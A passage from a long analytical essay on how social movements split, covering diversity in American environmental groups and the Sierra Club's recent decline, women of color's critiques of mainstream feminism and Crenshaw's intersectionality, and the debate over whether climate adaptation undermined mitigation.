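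Stover blamed the terms of the job. The big groups paid below-market salaries and expected recruits to have volunteered in the movement first, which rules out many people who need the money. He added that minorities who wanted non-profit work tended to choose organizations that directly helped their own communities. So even without prejudice in hiring, the conservation groups' priorities would have kept some candidates away.

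In 2018 the psychologist Adam Pearson and colleagues tested the belief that minorities care less about the environment. They asked a nationally representative sample of 1,212 American adults how concerned they were about the environment and how concerned they thought various groups were. Respondents thought people of color and people on low incomes were less concerned than white and wealthier people, but the groups they underrated were among the most concerned. Respondents of color made the same mistake as white respondents, and both associated the word "environmentalist" with white, well-educated people.

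The old belief was therefore wrong, but it could perpetuate itself. A recruiter who holds it looks for candidates in the usual places, and a Black student who holds it may assume that an environmental career is for somebody else. However, surveys of general environmental concern do not show what people would protect first. Someone worried about a refinery and someone worried about a wilderness can give identical answers.

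Some environmentalists defend putting wilderness first on principle. Kevin DeLuca, a communication scholar who would put ecosystems before people, told High Country News that society already spends far more on human problems than on wild land, and that the Sierra Club's spending in cities leaves it less money for wild land in Utah. He makes the same distraction argument, but from the mainstream side.

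Communities of color also disagree among themselves. In 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council symbolically banned the Sierra Club and three other groups from its land because they had helped close a power station that bought the tribe's coal. But many leaders of the campaign against coal were Hopi or Navajo, so a conservation group that wants to defer to the community has to choose whom to listen to.

### Staff and money since 1990

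Stover predicted in 1990 that the strains would disappear once the large groups put minorities on their boards. Nobody could test this for a long time. Dorceta Taylor of the University of Michigan surveyed 191 environmental non-profits, 74 government agencies and 28 foundations and interviewed 21 environmental leaders. In her summary of the results, *The Green Insiders' Club* (2014), Taylor reported that people of color were 36% of the American population but 12.4% of the non-profits' staff. Their share shrank with seniority, from 22.5% of interns to 12% of leaders and 4.6% of board members. None of the organisations with the largest budgets had a president or vice-president of color.

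Taylor attributed this to unconscious bias and hiring by word of mouth. Her strongest evidence against a simple shortage of candidates is that people of color held 29% of science and engineering jobs. The organisations could also diversify when they wanted to. Promoting women was their most common diversity measure, and women held more than half of the leadership posts in the study, though most of these women were white. Far more respondents said that someone should introduce measures such as training programmes for minorities than said their own organisation was likely to.

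She described a "green ceiling" of 12–16% that had lasted for decades. Stover estimated that people of color made up only 2% of professional staff in the leading groups in 1990, so there may have been more progress than "green ceiling" implies. However, the two figures cover different jobs and organisations.

Green 2.0, a watchdog that began in 2013, has published figures on the sector every year since 2017. According to Philanthropy News Digest, people of color were 33.0% of full-time staff at the non-profits in its 2021 edition and 36.5% a year later. That is within the range the Southwest Organizing Project demanded in 1990, though about three decades after its deadline. But the project had asked for people of color at every level, and Green 2.0's full-time figures exclude senior staff and heads of organisations. Axios' *Anti-DEI efforts apparently hurting environmental sector* (2023)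 reports that about 68% of heads were white in the 2023 edition and that the number of senior staff of color had not grown.

The share of people of color then fell by 9% among full-time staff, 4% among heads and 3% on boards, according to Green 2.0's *2024 Transparency Report* (2024). These appear to be percentage points, since Green 2.0 says the 4% fall among heads erased two-thirds of an earlier 6% gain. If so, the share among full-time staff would be back to roughly its 2021 level. Green 2.0 calls this the first decline in its report's history, but Mother Jones' *The Green Movement Has a Diversity Problem. And It’s Getting Worse* (2019) described a fall between the report's 2017 and 2018 editions.

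The drop in 2024 may be partly due to a change in which organisations took part. Participation is voluntary, and several small land trusts and regional groups chose to take part that year, while the Climate Justice Alliance, the Indigenous Environmental Network and the Deep South Center for Environmental Justice did not. Such changes can move the average even if no organisation hires or loses anyone. The series also doesn't show whether people left because they were unwelcome, lost their jobs in budget cuts or found better ones.

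Funding changed less than staffing. Researchers at The New School in New York examined the grants that twelve large environmental funders made in the Midwest and the Gulf South in 2016 and 2017. Of about $1.3 billion, roughly 1% went to groups dedicated to environmental justice. Other grantees may have done some justice work too, but even with a generous allowance for that, the share would be very small. If exclusion explains the split, repairing it would take both jobs and funding, and by this measure the funders had hardly begun on the funding.

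The Sierra Club did more than most. The March letter led it to start an environmental justice programme in 1992. At the club's centenary that year, Fischer called for a "friendly takeover" by people of color, and he left soon afterwards. By 2010 the programme had 12 organisers, mostly people of color, and a budget of about $1 million. Leslie Fields, the lawyer who ran it, told High Country News that her staff worked at the request of communities, which is close to what the signatories had wanted. The programme helped local campaigners close a copper smelter in El Paso that had released lead and arsenic on both sides of the Mexican border.

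### The Sierra Club's decline

The club later took on many causes besides environmental justice, and its critics say this nearly destroyed it. Fahrenthold and Brown (2025), in *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, reported for the New York Times that the club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019. It had been through three rounds of layoffs since 2022 while trying to close a projected $40 million deficit. In their account, the club was rich with donations during Donald Trump's first term and spread into racial justice, labour rights, gay rights and immigrants' rights, which made it lose its focus and then its strength.

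Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* quotes the article at length. One extract describes a 2019 budget that gave equity work the equivalent of 108 full-time employees. Jim Dougherty, a board member, complained that only two employees were defending the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, but no other board member agreed. Jonathan Zasloff, the law professor who wrote the post, thinks that left-wing staff pulled the club away from its more moderate supporters and that liberal board members found it hard to object to anything presented as racial justice.

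The club's executive director disputes most of this. In *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, Blackford (2025) puts the number of members and supporters at 3.38 million, including active email lists, and says the club has changed how it counts. She also says there were never 108 people working only on equity. This is compatible with the Times account, which reported that most of the 108 were existing employees with redirected duties.

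Blackford also says that the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017, and that 2019 was exceptional because a fundraising campaign brought in gifts covering several years. That is a fair objection to starting from 2019, but starting from 2017 makes the club's finances look better than they were. InfluenceWatch's *Sierra Club* gives its 2024 revenue as $169 million. If the $20 million refers to total revenue, income grew by about 13% while American prices rose by more than a quarter.

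The best evidence of decline is the 27% fall in dues-paying members between the start of 2021 and 2025, which Blackford did not challenge in her letter. The projected $40 million deficit is weaker evidence. The New Republic's *The Fight Between the Sierra Club and Its Union Is Getting Ugly* reported the same projection in 2023, when it was the reason for a restructuring. By 2024 the club's expenses exceeded its revenue by less than $3 million, and in June 2025 its board approved a budget of $144 million, well below its spending the year before.

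The fall has other possible causes. A spokesman blamed the economy for the fundraising problems of 2023. Karpf, who studies social movements and sits on the club's board, points out that donations to environmental groups rise when a hostile president first takes office, and that a second victory shocks people less. He thinks the pandemic did more than half of the damage inside the club, because volunteers stopped meeting in person and came to trust one another less. As a director, he has reason to prefer causes the board couldn't control. But nobody seems to have compared the club with similar groups that kept to conservation, so there is no good way to tell how much of the fall came from its politics.

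The club's conflicts also differed from the dispute of 1990. Ben Jealous, a civil rights leader and former president of the NAACP, became executive director in 2023, but his appointment did not prevent a staff revolt. In June 2024, according to Montgomery Perspective's *Sierra Club Staff Votes No Confidence in Ben Jealous* (2024), 91.2% of those who voted in the club's two staff unions declared no confidence in him and his executive team. They were angry about layoffs and senior managers' pay, and weren't asking the club to return to focusing on wilderness. The board fired him the following year. The wider programme that the Times described also went far beyond the 12 organisers who worked on polluted neighbourhoods, so even if it failed, that would not show that repairing the old rift had ruined the club.

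### What a more diverse staff could not settle

In July 2019, national organisations, including the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, joined environmental justice groups in publishing the Equitable and Just National Climate Platform. Both sides agreed that climate policy should reduce local pollution as well as greenhouse gases. The platform brought them closer on their demands than anything they had done together in the 1990s. Blackford still named it among the club's coalitions in 2025.

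Conservation groups and environmental justice groups still disagreed about California's carbon market. Since 2013 the state has capped total emissions from large polluters and let them buy and sell permits to emit. Carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so supporters want companies to make cuts where they are cheapest. But a refinery also releases pollutants that harm its neighbours. If its owner buys permits instead of cutting emissions, the state can meet its climate target while the air near the refinery gets no cleaner. Environmental justice groups sued the state over its plans in 2009. When legislators extended the market in 2017, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council supported the extension and the California Environmental Justice Alliance opposed it.

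Part of this dispute is about facts. In 2018 Lara Cushing and colleagues found that greenhouse gas emissions had risen at about half of the regulated facilities after trading began, and that the neighbourhoods around those facilities had more poor people and people of color. Danae Hernandez-Cortes and Kyle Meng later modelled where the pollution travelled, estimated the market's own effect, and concluded that the market had narrowed the gap in exposure between disadvantaged communities and others. Both findings can be right, since emissions can rise at many plants in a growing economy and still be lower than they would have been without a market.

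Better estimates might bring the sides closer, but the two sides also want different things. The national groups mainly want the state's total emissions to fall at a price voters will accept. The justice groups want cuts at particular plants and a say in which ones, but a market leaves that choice to the plants' owners. Stover's prediction fails here. By 2017 the big groups had hired more people of color, and the Natural Resources Defense Council had been working with justice groups for 27 years, yet the Council still supported a policy that California's main alliance of such groups opposed.

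Exclusion did harm by keeping qualified people out of jobs and letting conservationists support the El Malpais bill without facing anyone from Acoma at work. It probably also explains why so many conservationists mistook a dispute about land and pollution for a request for jobs. But the 1990 signatories already disagreed with the Group of Ten about what the environment was and whose use of it should come first. When the big groups came to share the activists' view, as they did over the Vernon incinerator, the two sides worked together even though the groups' staffs were still almost entirely white.

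## Whose interests does a movement serve? Women of color and mainstream feminism

Unlike American conservation groups, which claimed to speak for nature, feminists claimed to speak for women. In the 1970s, women of color began to complain that when the movement's best-known organisations and writers said "women", they meant white, middle-class women. A movement may neglect part of its own constituency because of how it defines the problem, even if nobody wants to leave anyone out, and staff surveys can't detect this kind of neglect.

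### What the critics wrote

The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists in Boston, set out its politics in a statement dated April 1977. The members wrote that they found it hard to separate race, class and sex oppression because they usually experienced them at the same time. As an example of oppression that was neither solely racial nor solely sexual, they gave white men's rape of Black women as a means of political repression. They used the term "identity politics" for their belief that the most radical politics comes from people working to end their own oppression. But they rejected separatism, since they needed Black men as allies against racism while fighting them over sexism.

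They accused white women of making little effort to understand and combat their own racism. Unlike the activists in Albuquerque, they did not ask for jobs or board seats. They wrote that ending racism in the white women's movement was work for white women, but that they would keep demanding that it happen.

The critic bell hooks traced the problem back to the campaign for women's suffrage in *Ain't I a Woman* (1981). In *Feminist Theory: From Margin to Center* (1984), she criticized Betty Friedan's bestseller *The Feminine Mystique*, which described housewives' frustration and encouraged them to have careers. She pointed out that Friedan was describing college-educated white wives and had not discussed who would clean their houses and mind their children while they worked. She also asked which men women wanted to be equal to, since men were not equal to one another.

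Cherríe Moraga and Gloria Anzaldúa collected similar criticism from Black, Latina, Asian American and Native American women in their anthology *This Bridge Called My Back* (1981). One contributor, the poet Audre Lorde, had made hooks's point about housework at a 1979 feminist conference in New York, where the organisers had confined Black feminists and lesbians to a single panel.

The quarrel was also about policy. In the 1970s campaigners wanted a 30-day waiting period before sterilisation, because doctors had sterilised poor women of color without proper consent. The abortion-rights group NARAL opposed the rule. Doctors were refusing to sterilise many white women who asked for it. A waiting period would protect some women and obstruct others, so appealing to the interests of women in general could not settle the matter.

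### The layoffs at General Motors

Crenshaw, a legal scholar, argued in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) that American courts had made the same mistake as feminists. She began with a lawsuit five Black women had brought against General Motors and their union over layoffs at a St. Louis car plant. The fullest figures are in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's opinion, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977).

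Before 1970 the plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor. General Motors kept women off most of the assembly line, citing state laws that limited their working hours. It employed women to make seats and upholstery in the "cushion room", but none of them was Black. It hired its first Black women for production work in 1970 and had hired 154 by the end of 1973, 137 of them that year.

During a recession in January 1974, General Motors followed its union contract and laid off the newest workers first, which meant everyone who had started after 24 May 1968. The workforce fell by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, but every Black woman in production lost her job. The layoffs were based on starting date, not race or sex, but the company had hired no Black woman early enough to escape them.

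The trial judge ruled that the women could sue over race or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He rejected the sex claim partly because General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act took effect. Crenshaw pointed out that those women were white, so the judge had counted white women's jobs as evidence that the company had treated Black women fairly.

The judge did not find that General Motors also passed a test for race, although popular retellings say it did because it had employed Black men. He thought the race claim was viable and wanted the women to pursue it through another lawsuit against the company. They objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. When the judge in the other lawsuit refused to combine the cases, the first judge dismissed theirs. A race test could still have failed the women in the same way as the sex test. If enough Black men had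 kept their jobs, the figures for Black workers as a whole would have hidden what happened to the women.

Crenshaw called this problem intersectionality. Two or more kinds of disadvantage can combine to cause a harm that someone checking for each kind separately will miss. She compared it to an accident at a crossroads, where a car from either street, or from both, may have hit the victim. In her analogy, the judge was like someone who refuses to call an ambulance until somebody identifies a single driver.

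In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court made the opposite mistake. It would not let a Black woman represent all the company's female employees because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, and so might not represent white women adequately. The other court had treated Black women as too similar to white women to have a claim of their own. Crenshaw thought both courts had taken white women's experience as the standard for sex discrimination.

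In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru brought this method into AI ethics with *Gender Shades*, an early audit of commercial face-analysis software. It reported error rates for darker-skinned women separately from those for all women or all darker-skinned people.

The St. Louis case illustrates the reasoning better than it illustrates the consequences. Crenshaw acknowledged that other courts had read the law as protecting Black women as a group. In 1977 the appeal judges said they did not entirely agree with the trial judge's reasoning, and they upheld part of the decision on different grounds. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the Civil Rights Act protected genuine seniority systems even if they prolonged the effects of earlier discrimination, so the women would probably have lost their challenge to the seniority rule even if the trial judge had let them combine their claims.

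Crenshaw thought it more likely that feminists and civil rights leaders had accepted the prevailing way of thinking about discrimination without questioning it than that they lacked the will to include Black women. On this account, exclusion can happen without gatekeepers guarding their own positions. It is also harder to repair, because Crenshaw did not expect a movement to solve the problem by adding Black women to an unchanged analysis.

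### Did women of color break away?

The sociologist Benita Roth argues in *Separate Roads to Feminism* (2003) that Black, Chicana and white feminists built distinct movements, which grew out of Black liberation, the Chicano movement and the white left. She disputes the common account that white women started the feminist movement of the 1960s and women of color left after finding it racist. She attributes the separation to inequality between the women's communities, loyalty to the people they already campaigned with, and competition among the radical movements of the time.

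Roth traces Black feminism to changes in the civil rights movement. Women had held important positions in its Southern community organisations. By the mid-1960s the movement was becoming younger and more Northern, and a male-centred form of Black nationalism was gaining influence. Activists encouraged women to take supporting roles, and many women objected. Their first quarrel as feminists was often with Black men, so white feminists' racism can't have been the original reason Black women organised on their own.

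In *Women's Liberation*, the historian Sara Evans (2015) describes "parallel streams" that were not always aware of each other. She took part in the movement and has an obvious interest in defending it, but she also admits that white women too often presumed to speak for everyone. Black activists had told white allies to work in white communities, and some white feminists borrowed the idea of a separate movement from Black Power. Evans blames academics of the 1980s and 1990s for establishing the belief that 1970s feminists were all white and middle class. Those academics were more interested in theory than in what activists had done, and historians had not yet studied the movement's papers.

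Some women of color left mainstream groups, or felt pushed to. Irene Blea, a Chicana activist whom Roth interviewed, remembered women at a NOW meeting in Denver telling her to choose between being a Chicana and being female. But separation wasn't inevitable, since Black women were also among NOW's leaders, as Roth notes in *Organizing One's Own*, and activists of different races met and borrowed ideas from each other.

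The history of the Combahee River Collective fits both accounts. Its members wrote that Black women had belonged to the feminist movement from the start, and that by 1973 some had felt the need for a group of their own, the National Black Feminist Organization. The Boston women who formed the Collective began meeting after one of that organization's conferences. Although they shared a race and a sex with its other members, they left because they found it too bourgeois, and they later disagreed among themselves about class and politics.

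On this evidence, organisation explains more of the separation than it does in the usual account. Women already active in a movement tended to become feminists inside it. Exclusion may better explain why the separate movements later found it so hard to work together.

### Where advocacy groups put their effort

Crenshaw worked from court cases and texts, which can't show how common the neglect was. The political scientist Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 national organisations that represented women, people of color and people on low incomes, and interviewed officers at 40 of them, for her book *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007). She describes the method in *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*. Officers rated how active their organisation had been on four issues between 1990 and 2000, on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the four, Social Security, was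 the same for everyone. The others depended on the kind of organisation. For women's groups they were:

- violence against women, which could affect any woman;
- affirmative action in higher education, which mainly affected women with a college education, an advantaged subgroup;
- welfare reform, which mainly affected women on low incomes, a disadvantaged subgroup.

Strolovitch found that a large majority of organisations were significantly less active on the issues of disadvantaged subgroups than on those of advantaged subgroups. This was true even when the disadvantaged subgroup's issue affected more people, and after she controlled for other possible causes. Women's groups, for example, did more about affirmative action in universities than about the 1996 welfare law. Organisations were somewhat more likely to join coalitions on a disadvantaged subgroup's issue, but they put less money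 and energy into those coalitions.

The most extreme result came from organisations that campaigned for people on low incomes. Only eight of the 66 had done anything about public funding for reproductive health services, and their average score was 1.16. No other kind of organisation scored so low on any of the 22 issues. Reproductive rights groups did more, but they put much less effort into public funding than into late-term abortion or insurance coverage.

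Officers often assumed that some other organisation would deal with such issues, or that their main work would eventually benefit everyone. The division of labour that Zald and McCarthy recommend for avoiding quarrels can therefore leave some people unrepresented. For example, a poor woman who needs an abortion falls outside every group's speciality, even though each speciality is sensible.

The funding result may exaggerate the neglect. Abortion divides voters and donors, so an economic group could avoid the issue for tactical reasons without being indifferent to poor women. This objection applies less to the survey as a whole, which covered many less divisive issues. LSE's *How interest group advocacy is shaped by state policy environments* reports similar neglect in a later survey of state-level groups.

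### Attempts at repair

In 1994 a group of Black women at a meeting in Chicago coined the term "reproductive justice". They thought the language of "choice" did little for women who could not afford an abortion, or who struggled to keep and raise the children they had. Campaigners for reproductive justice came to demand the right not to have a child, which was the mainstream groups' main demand, along with the right to have one and the right to raise children in safety.

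Ten years later, the large abortion-rights groups were planning a demonstration in Washington called the "March for Freedom of Choice". They asked SisterSong, a coalition of women of color, for support. Its leaders wanted a broader message and a role in the planning. The organisers renamed the demonstration the March for Women's Lives, and Black and Latina health organisations joined the steering committee. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in April 2004.

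This repair went further than the conservation groups' promises of 1990, since the challengers gained seats and changed the message. Both happened together, so the march can't show which mattered more. A one-day event also can't show whether the large groups spent their budgets differently afterwards. Advocates interviewed for *Bridging borders*, a later study of abortion campaigns in Latin America and the United States, said more people in the movement now recognised its connections with racism, immigration and poverty, but they still wanted the movement to do more about those connections.

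Separate organising need not weaken a movement, and groups may be able to repair a split without merging. The political scientist S. Laurel Weldon compared policies on violence against women across the 50 US states and found that governments tended to respond better where women of color had their own organisations. This is a correlation, and a sympathetic state government might both respond better and encourage such organisations to form. Weldon also studied the global campaign against such violence and argued that women from rich and poor countries began to cooperate after activists agreed to include members of disadvantaged groups among their representatives, support those groups' separate organisations, and let dissenters formally express their disagreement.

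The Women's March of January 2017 put these ideas into practice on a much larger scale. It began with a Facebook post by Teresa Shook, a retired lawyer in Hawaii. After complaints that the first organisers were all white, three women of color joined the leadership. *The geography of sentiment towards the Women's March of 2017* lists the eight "Unity Principles" the organisers adopted, which covered immigrants' rights, disability rights, workers' rights and environmental justice as well as reproductive rights and ending violence. More than 500,000 people marched in Washington.

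*Intersectionality takes it to the streets* (Fisher, Dow and Ray, 2017) studied whether such a broad coalition could work. It surveyed 527 people in the Washington crowd, with a response rate of 92.5% according to The Society Pages. Women's rights were the most common motive, but many people came for a combination of causes, which varied with their race, sex and sexuality. The crowd was much less varied in education. Lund University reports that more than 86% of those surveyed had a bachelor's degree, compared with about a third of American adults. Since the survey covered only people who turned up, it can't show whether the broad agenda attracted more people than it put off.

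When a movement adds a demand, it can lose people who agree with all its other demands. Before the march, some white women cancelled their trips after Black activists told them on social media to examine their own privilege. The organisers also dropped an anti-abortion feminist group from their list of partners because it rejected one of the march's principles.

The diverse leadership that had answered the original complaint did not prevent a worse dispute in 2018, when critics accused the leaders of tolerating antisemitism. Tamika Mallory, one of the leaders, had attended a speech by Louis Farrakhan, the head of the Nation of Islam, who has a long record of antisemitic statements. The leaders condemned antisemitism and rejected the charge, but Shook called on them to resign, and several national organisations were no longer listed as sponsors for the 2019 march. In New York, rival groups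 held separate events that year. Three of the four leaders left in 2019.

Critics of broad agendas argue that a movement should concentrate on what most of its supporters share, and the Sierra Club's troubles have made this argument more popular. One director in Strolovitch's study thought that only "a strong populist economics" could protect liberal causes, because it would persuade white men to vote for their financial interests. A narrow agenda may win more votes, but it makes supporters whose problems are less widely shared wait for help. The women at General Motors would have gained little from a campaign that only sought to get the company to hire women.

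A broad agenda doesn't guarantee that a movement will work on all of it, either. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* describes a joint interview with the labour organiser Jane McAlevey and one of the march's organisers. McAlevey pointed out that unions are the country's largest organisations of women. Asked whether the march would demand a mass expansion of unions, the march organiser replied, "That's actually not my topic", although workers' rights were one of the march's eight principles.

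## Did planning for climate damage weaken the effort to cut emissions?

In the 1990s many campaigners against climate change avoided discussing how people could prepare for it, because they feared such discussion would weaken support for cutting emissions. AI ethics researchers have a similar worry about talk of extinction. Psychologists have tested the climate worry and found little sign that people care less about emissions after reading about preparations for a warmer world. The evidence about politicians and donors is weaker, and campaigners had good reason to worry about some of them.

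Climate specialists call the effort to limit warming "mitigation", which mostly means burning less coal, oil and gas. "Adaptation" means adjusting to the effects of warming, for example by building sea walls or planting crops that tolerate drought. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, also counts benefiting from a new climate as adaptation.

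### The taboo on adaptation

When the geographer Ian Burton took up adaptation in the 1990s, none of his colleagues volunteered to join him. *The Fervent Debate Over the Best Way to Confront Global Warming* (Ostrander, 2022) quotes his slightly tongue-in-cheek summary of how mitigation specialists responded: "You're the enemy." Al Gore, then a US senator, was more serious in *Earth in the Balance* (1992), where he called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything a "kind of laziness, an arrogant faith" in their ability to save themselves in time.

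Another geographer, Robert Kates, described two opposing camps in 1997, both of which saw little value in research on adaptation. "Preventionists" thought that climate change could be catastrophic and that planning for it would weaken the will to cut emissions. "Adaptationists" thought that people and markets would adjust without a plan. In *“The Skeptics Agenda” and What Science Now Says about Global Warming*, Kates (2000) later set out the sceptics' case, which ended with the assurance that "we will adapt", so anyone who wanted governments to prepare for damage could easily be mistaken for a sceptic.

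*Lifting the Taboo on Adaptation* (Pielke, Prins, Rayner and colleagues, 2007), published in *Nature*, described planning for climate damage as a taboo. It quoted an earlier comparison with religious conservatives' distaste for sex education in schools. In both cases, people feared that making a behaviour safer would encourage it.

Official documents discussed adaptation throughout the 1990s, so "taboo" is too strong a word for official policy. The IPCC wrote in its first major report, in 1990, that some adaptation might be necessary. The 1992 UN climate convention, under which governments still negotiate, included a promise to help vulnerable developing countries with the cost of adapting. In 1993 an American congressional office advised that adaptation was inevitable if climate change was. Scheraga and Grambsch (1998) recommended that the United States both adapt and cut emissions.

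Few people worked on adapting to climate change. *Framing adaptation to climate change* (Horstmann, 2008) found that the IPCC's first two reports barely covered adaptation. Lara Hansen, who began working on it for the World Wildlife Fund in the early 2000s, joked with colleagues that all the world's adaptation experts could fit in an elevator.

Much of the testimony about the taboo on discussing adaptation comes from people who studied it and felt slighted, so they may exaggerate, but journalists noticed the taboo too. In 2000, The Christian Science Monitor's *THE SCOOP on global warming* reported that hard-core conservationists regarded adaptation as a form of appeasement. Ten years later, The Economist quoted an academic who said that mentioning adaptation had for years been "like farting at the dinner table" (quoted in Kloor 2010, *Getting Serious about Adaptation*).

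### Why campaigners kept quiet

In 2006 the environmental writer David Roberts was unusually frank in Grist, an American online magazine, about why he wanted the public to accept the need for emission cuts before turning to adaptation. He believed that business-friendly conservatives were trying to persuade people that warming would be mild and that they should keep emitting and adapt as they went. If the conservatives succeeded, he thought, the world would keep warming until adaptation bankrupted everyone. Once the public accepted the need for cuts, he wrote, it would be "crazy" not to spend money on preparing for the warming that nobody could prevent.

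Some people did hold the views Roberts argued against. *Adaptation is best option on climate change* (2007), an article on the website of IEMA, a British professional body for environmental managers, argued that most economists favoured only modest limits on emissions, at least at first, and that the IPCC had underrated adaptation. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg and the former British finance minister Nigel Lawson claimed that adapting would be far cheaper than cutting emissions.

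Roger Pielke, a political scientist and first author on the *Nature* article, wanted both adaptation and mitigation. In 2008 the Los Angeles Times reported that his research had led him to believe it was cheaper and more effective to adapt to warming than to fight it. Pielke (2008), in *LA Times on Adaptation*, called it a straw man to suggest that supporting adaptation meant opposing mitigation, though he later conceded that he could see how a reader might take the sentence that way. Oreskes, Stainforth and Smith (2010), in *Adaptation to Global Warming*, accepted that he supported both. But they pointed out that attention and resources are limited, so people can easily hear a plea for more adaptation as a plea for less mitigation. The newspaper's reporter had heard it that way, and he stood by his story.

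Pielke compared planning for climate damage and cutting emissions to two responses to heart disease, arguing that nobody thinks encouraging exercise undermines research on heart surgery. A reader of his blog replied that he had the analogy backwards, because exercise prevents the disease, as cutting emissions does, and people who trust surgeons to rescue them may exercise less.

Some campaigners also had an emotional reason to stay silent about adaptation, because planning for damage can sound like admitting defeat. *Prioritizing adaptation and mitigation in the climate movement*, a study of people who joined the 2019 Global Climate Strike, cites earlier research by Kleres and Wettergren on climate campaigners in rich countries, who saw fear and hopelessness as unproductive and kept them out of their strategy.

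Roberts and Pielke agreed that warming was dangerous and that emissions should fall. They disagreed mostly about what the public would conclude from hearing about adaptation, so this was largely what Benford calls a dispute over resonance. It faded within about twenty years.

### A treaty with a narrow definition

Pielke also thought the climate convention had a built-in bias against adaptation. The convention defines "climate change" as only the change that people cause by altering the atmosphere, whereas the IPCC counts any change in climate, whatever its cause. In *Misdefining “climate change”*, Pielke (2005) describes a thought experiment he used with students to show why the definition matters. In one world, greenhouse gases warm the planet, and in another, "Bright Sun World", a slightly stronger sun causes exactly the same warming and damage. Students often said at first that Bright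 Sun World needed no new policy, until someone pointed out that people on the coast would still want a house that could withstand a hurricane.

The definition also affected funding. The Global Environment Facility, which finances projects under the convention, would pay only for the part of a flood defence that dealt with the extra flooding caused by climate change. A poor country had to calculate that part and find someone else to pay for the rest, a position Pielke compared to something in a Joseph Heller novel.

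Pielke and colleagues reported that officials in the Philippines had begun to worry about a sea level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year while overlooking groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. A similar argument applies to malaria. One projection had the population at risk doubling to 8.8 billion by the 2080s without climate change, and climate change adding at most another 323 million. Being at risk is not the same as falling ill, but the figures suggest that someone whose only goal was to reduce malaria would not start by cutting emissions.

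Mitigation campaigners and Pielke disagreed about goals as well as tactics. The campaigners wanted to stop the harm that emissions cause, while Pielke wanted to reduce the harm that people suffer from the weather, whatever its cause. Governments later moved some way towards his view. Horstmann notes that a UN work programme that began in 2005 covered existing variations in climate as well as future change.

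### When doing less mitigation leaves people better off

Suppose campaigners were right that more adaptation means less mitigation. That would not prove that adaptation does harm, as a simple model can show. Let *m* be the amount of mitigation and *a* the amount of adaptation, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The total cost to society is:

m²/2 + a²/2 + 0.6(1 − a)(1 − m)

The first two terms are the costs of mitigation and adaptation, which rise increasingly steeply because people start with the cheapest measures. The third is the remaining damage, which is 0.6 without any mitigation or adaptation. For any given amount of adaptation, the best policy is to cut emissions until a little more mitigation would cost as much as the damage it prevents, which happens when m = 0.6(1 − a).

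With no adaptation, the best level of mitigation is 0.6. Mitigation then costs 0.18 and the remaining damage is 0.24, for a total of 0.42. If adaptation is 0.3, the best level of mitigation falls to 0.42, because each tonne of emissions does less harm. Society cuts emissions by less but is better off, because the total cost falls to about 0.377. A planner who could choose both would set each at 0.375, for a total cost of 0.375.

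Complacency could still push mitigation below its best level. But with adaptation at 0.3, mitigation would have to fall below about 0.13 to leave people worse off than with no adaptation and the best level of mitigation.

The model overstates the benefits of adaptation because it assumes that adaptation reduces every kind of damage. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that nobody can adapt to the melting of Greenland's ice sheet or the extinction of a species, and Pielke called this the best sort of argument for mitigation. Adding 0.3(1 − m) to the total cost, where m is the level of mitigation, accounts for such losses. If politics has held mitigation down to 0.2 and there is no adaptation, the total cost is then 0.74. If society raises adaptation to 0.3 but gives up mitigation altogether, the cost rises to 0.765. Without the added term, the same change would have lowered the cost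 from 0.50 to 0.465. Whether replacing mitigation with adaptation, the campaigners' worst fear, would leave society worse off therefore depends on how much of the damage adaptation cannot reduce.

Oreskes and colleagues concluded that nobody could say whether adapting to climate change would cost more or less than cutting emissions, and that this uncertainty was a reason to do both. They examined projections from 21 climate models and found that the models disagreed about whether summers in much of the American Midwest would become wetter or drier. A farmer there would have had to prepare for both possibilities.

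The model also treats the world as a single household, but a rich country can protect its own coast while its emissions help flood another country's. According to *Proposed solutions to anthropogenic climate change*, a literature review, countries do more environmental damage if they invest in adaptation before mitigation, because adapting first gives them a strategic advantage. A country that has already adapted presumably has less to lose by refusing to cut its emissions and leaving the cuts to others.

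### Does learning about adaptation reduce support for cuts?

In 2015 Amanda Carrico and colleagues tested whether learning about adaptation makes people less willing to support mitigation, and found little evidence that it does. The year before, Evans, Milfont and Lawrence had found that people in New Zealand who considered how their own area would have to adapt became more willing to reduce emissions.

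In 2016, Rachel Howell and colleagues published a larger test from Britain. They gave each of 800 people one of four texts, which discussed either adaptation or mitigation and presented it as a job either for individuals or for the government. Overall, attitudes to mitigation did not differ between people who read about adaptation and people who read about mitigation. Adaptation seemed to engage people who had not been very concerned about the climate, while mitigation appealed more to those who already were. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider small, but it could have missed a smaller one.

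Jan Urban and colleagues repeated this kind of test in four countries in 2021 and concluded that adaptation and mitigation did not undermine each other. Agreement between studies in different places is more persuasive than any one result. But these experiments measure what people think shortly after receiving information, so they can't show how voters would feel after living behind a new sea wall for twenty years.

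People sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. In the 1950s Burton learned that levees, the embankments that hold back rivers, could encourage people to build on the land behind them, so that a flood large enough to overwhelm the levee did more damage than it would have before. However, a voter who turns against emission cuts gains nothing as immediate as the house with a river view that someone gets by building behind a levee.

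Hansen thinks adaptation is "the gateway drug to mitigation". In 2006 she led a workshop in Florida for a couple of hundred people, including fishing and tourism businesses. That evening the organisers showed a simulation of a flood in the Florida Keys that left little above water except some highway bridges and a cemetery. The audience asked to see it three more times, and Hansen later heard that interest in mitigation had grown in the region. The organisers had also shown Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* that night, so the increased interest can't be attributed to the simulation alone.

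### Who wanted adaptation

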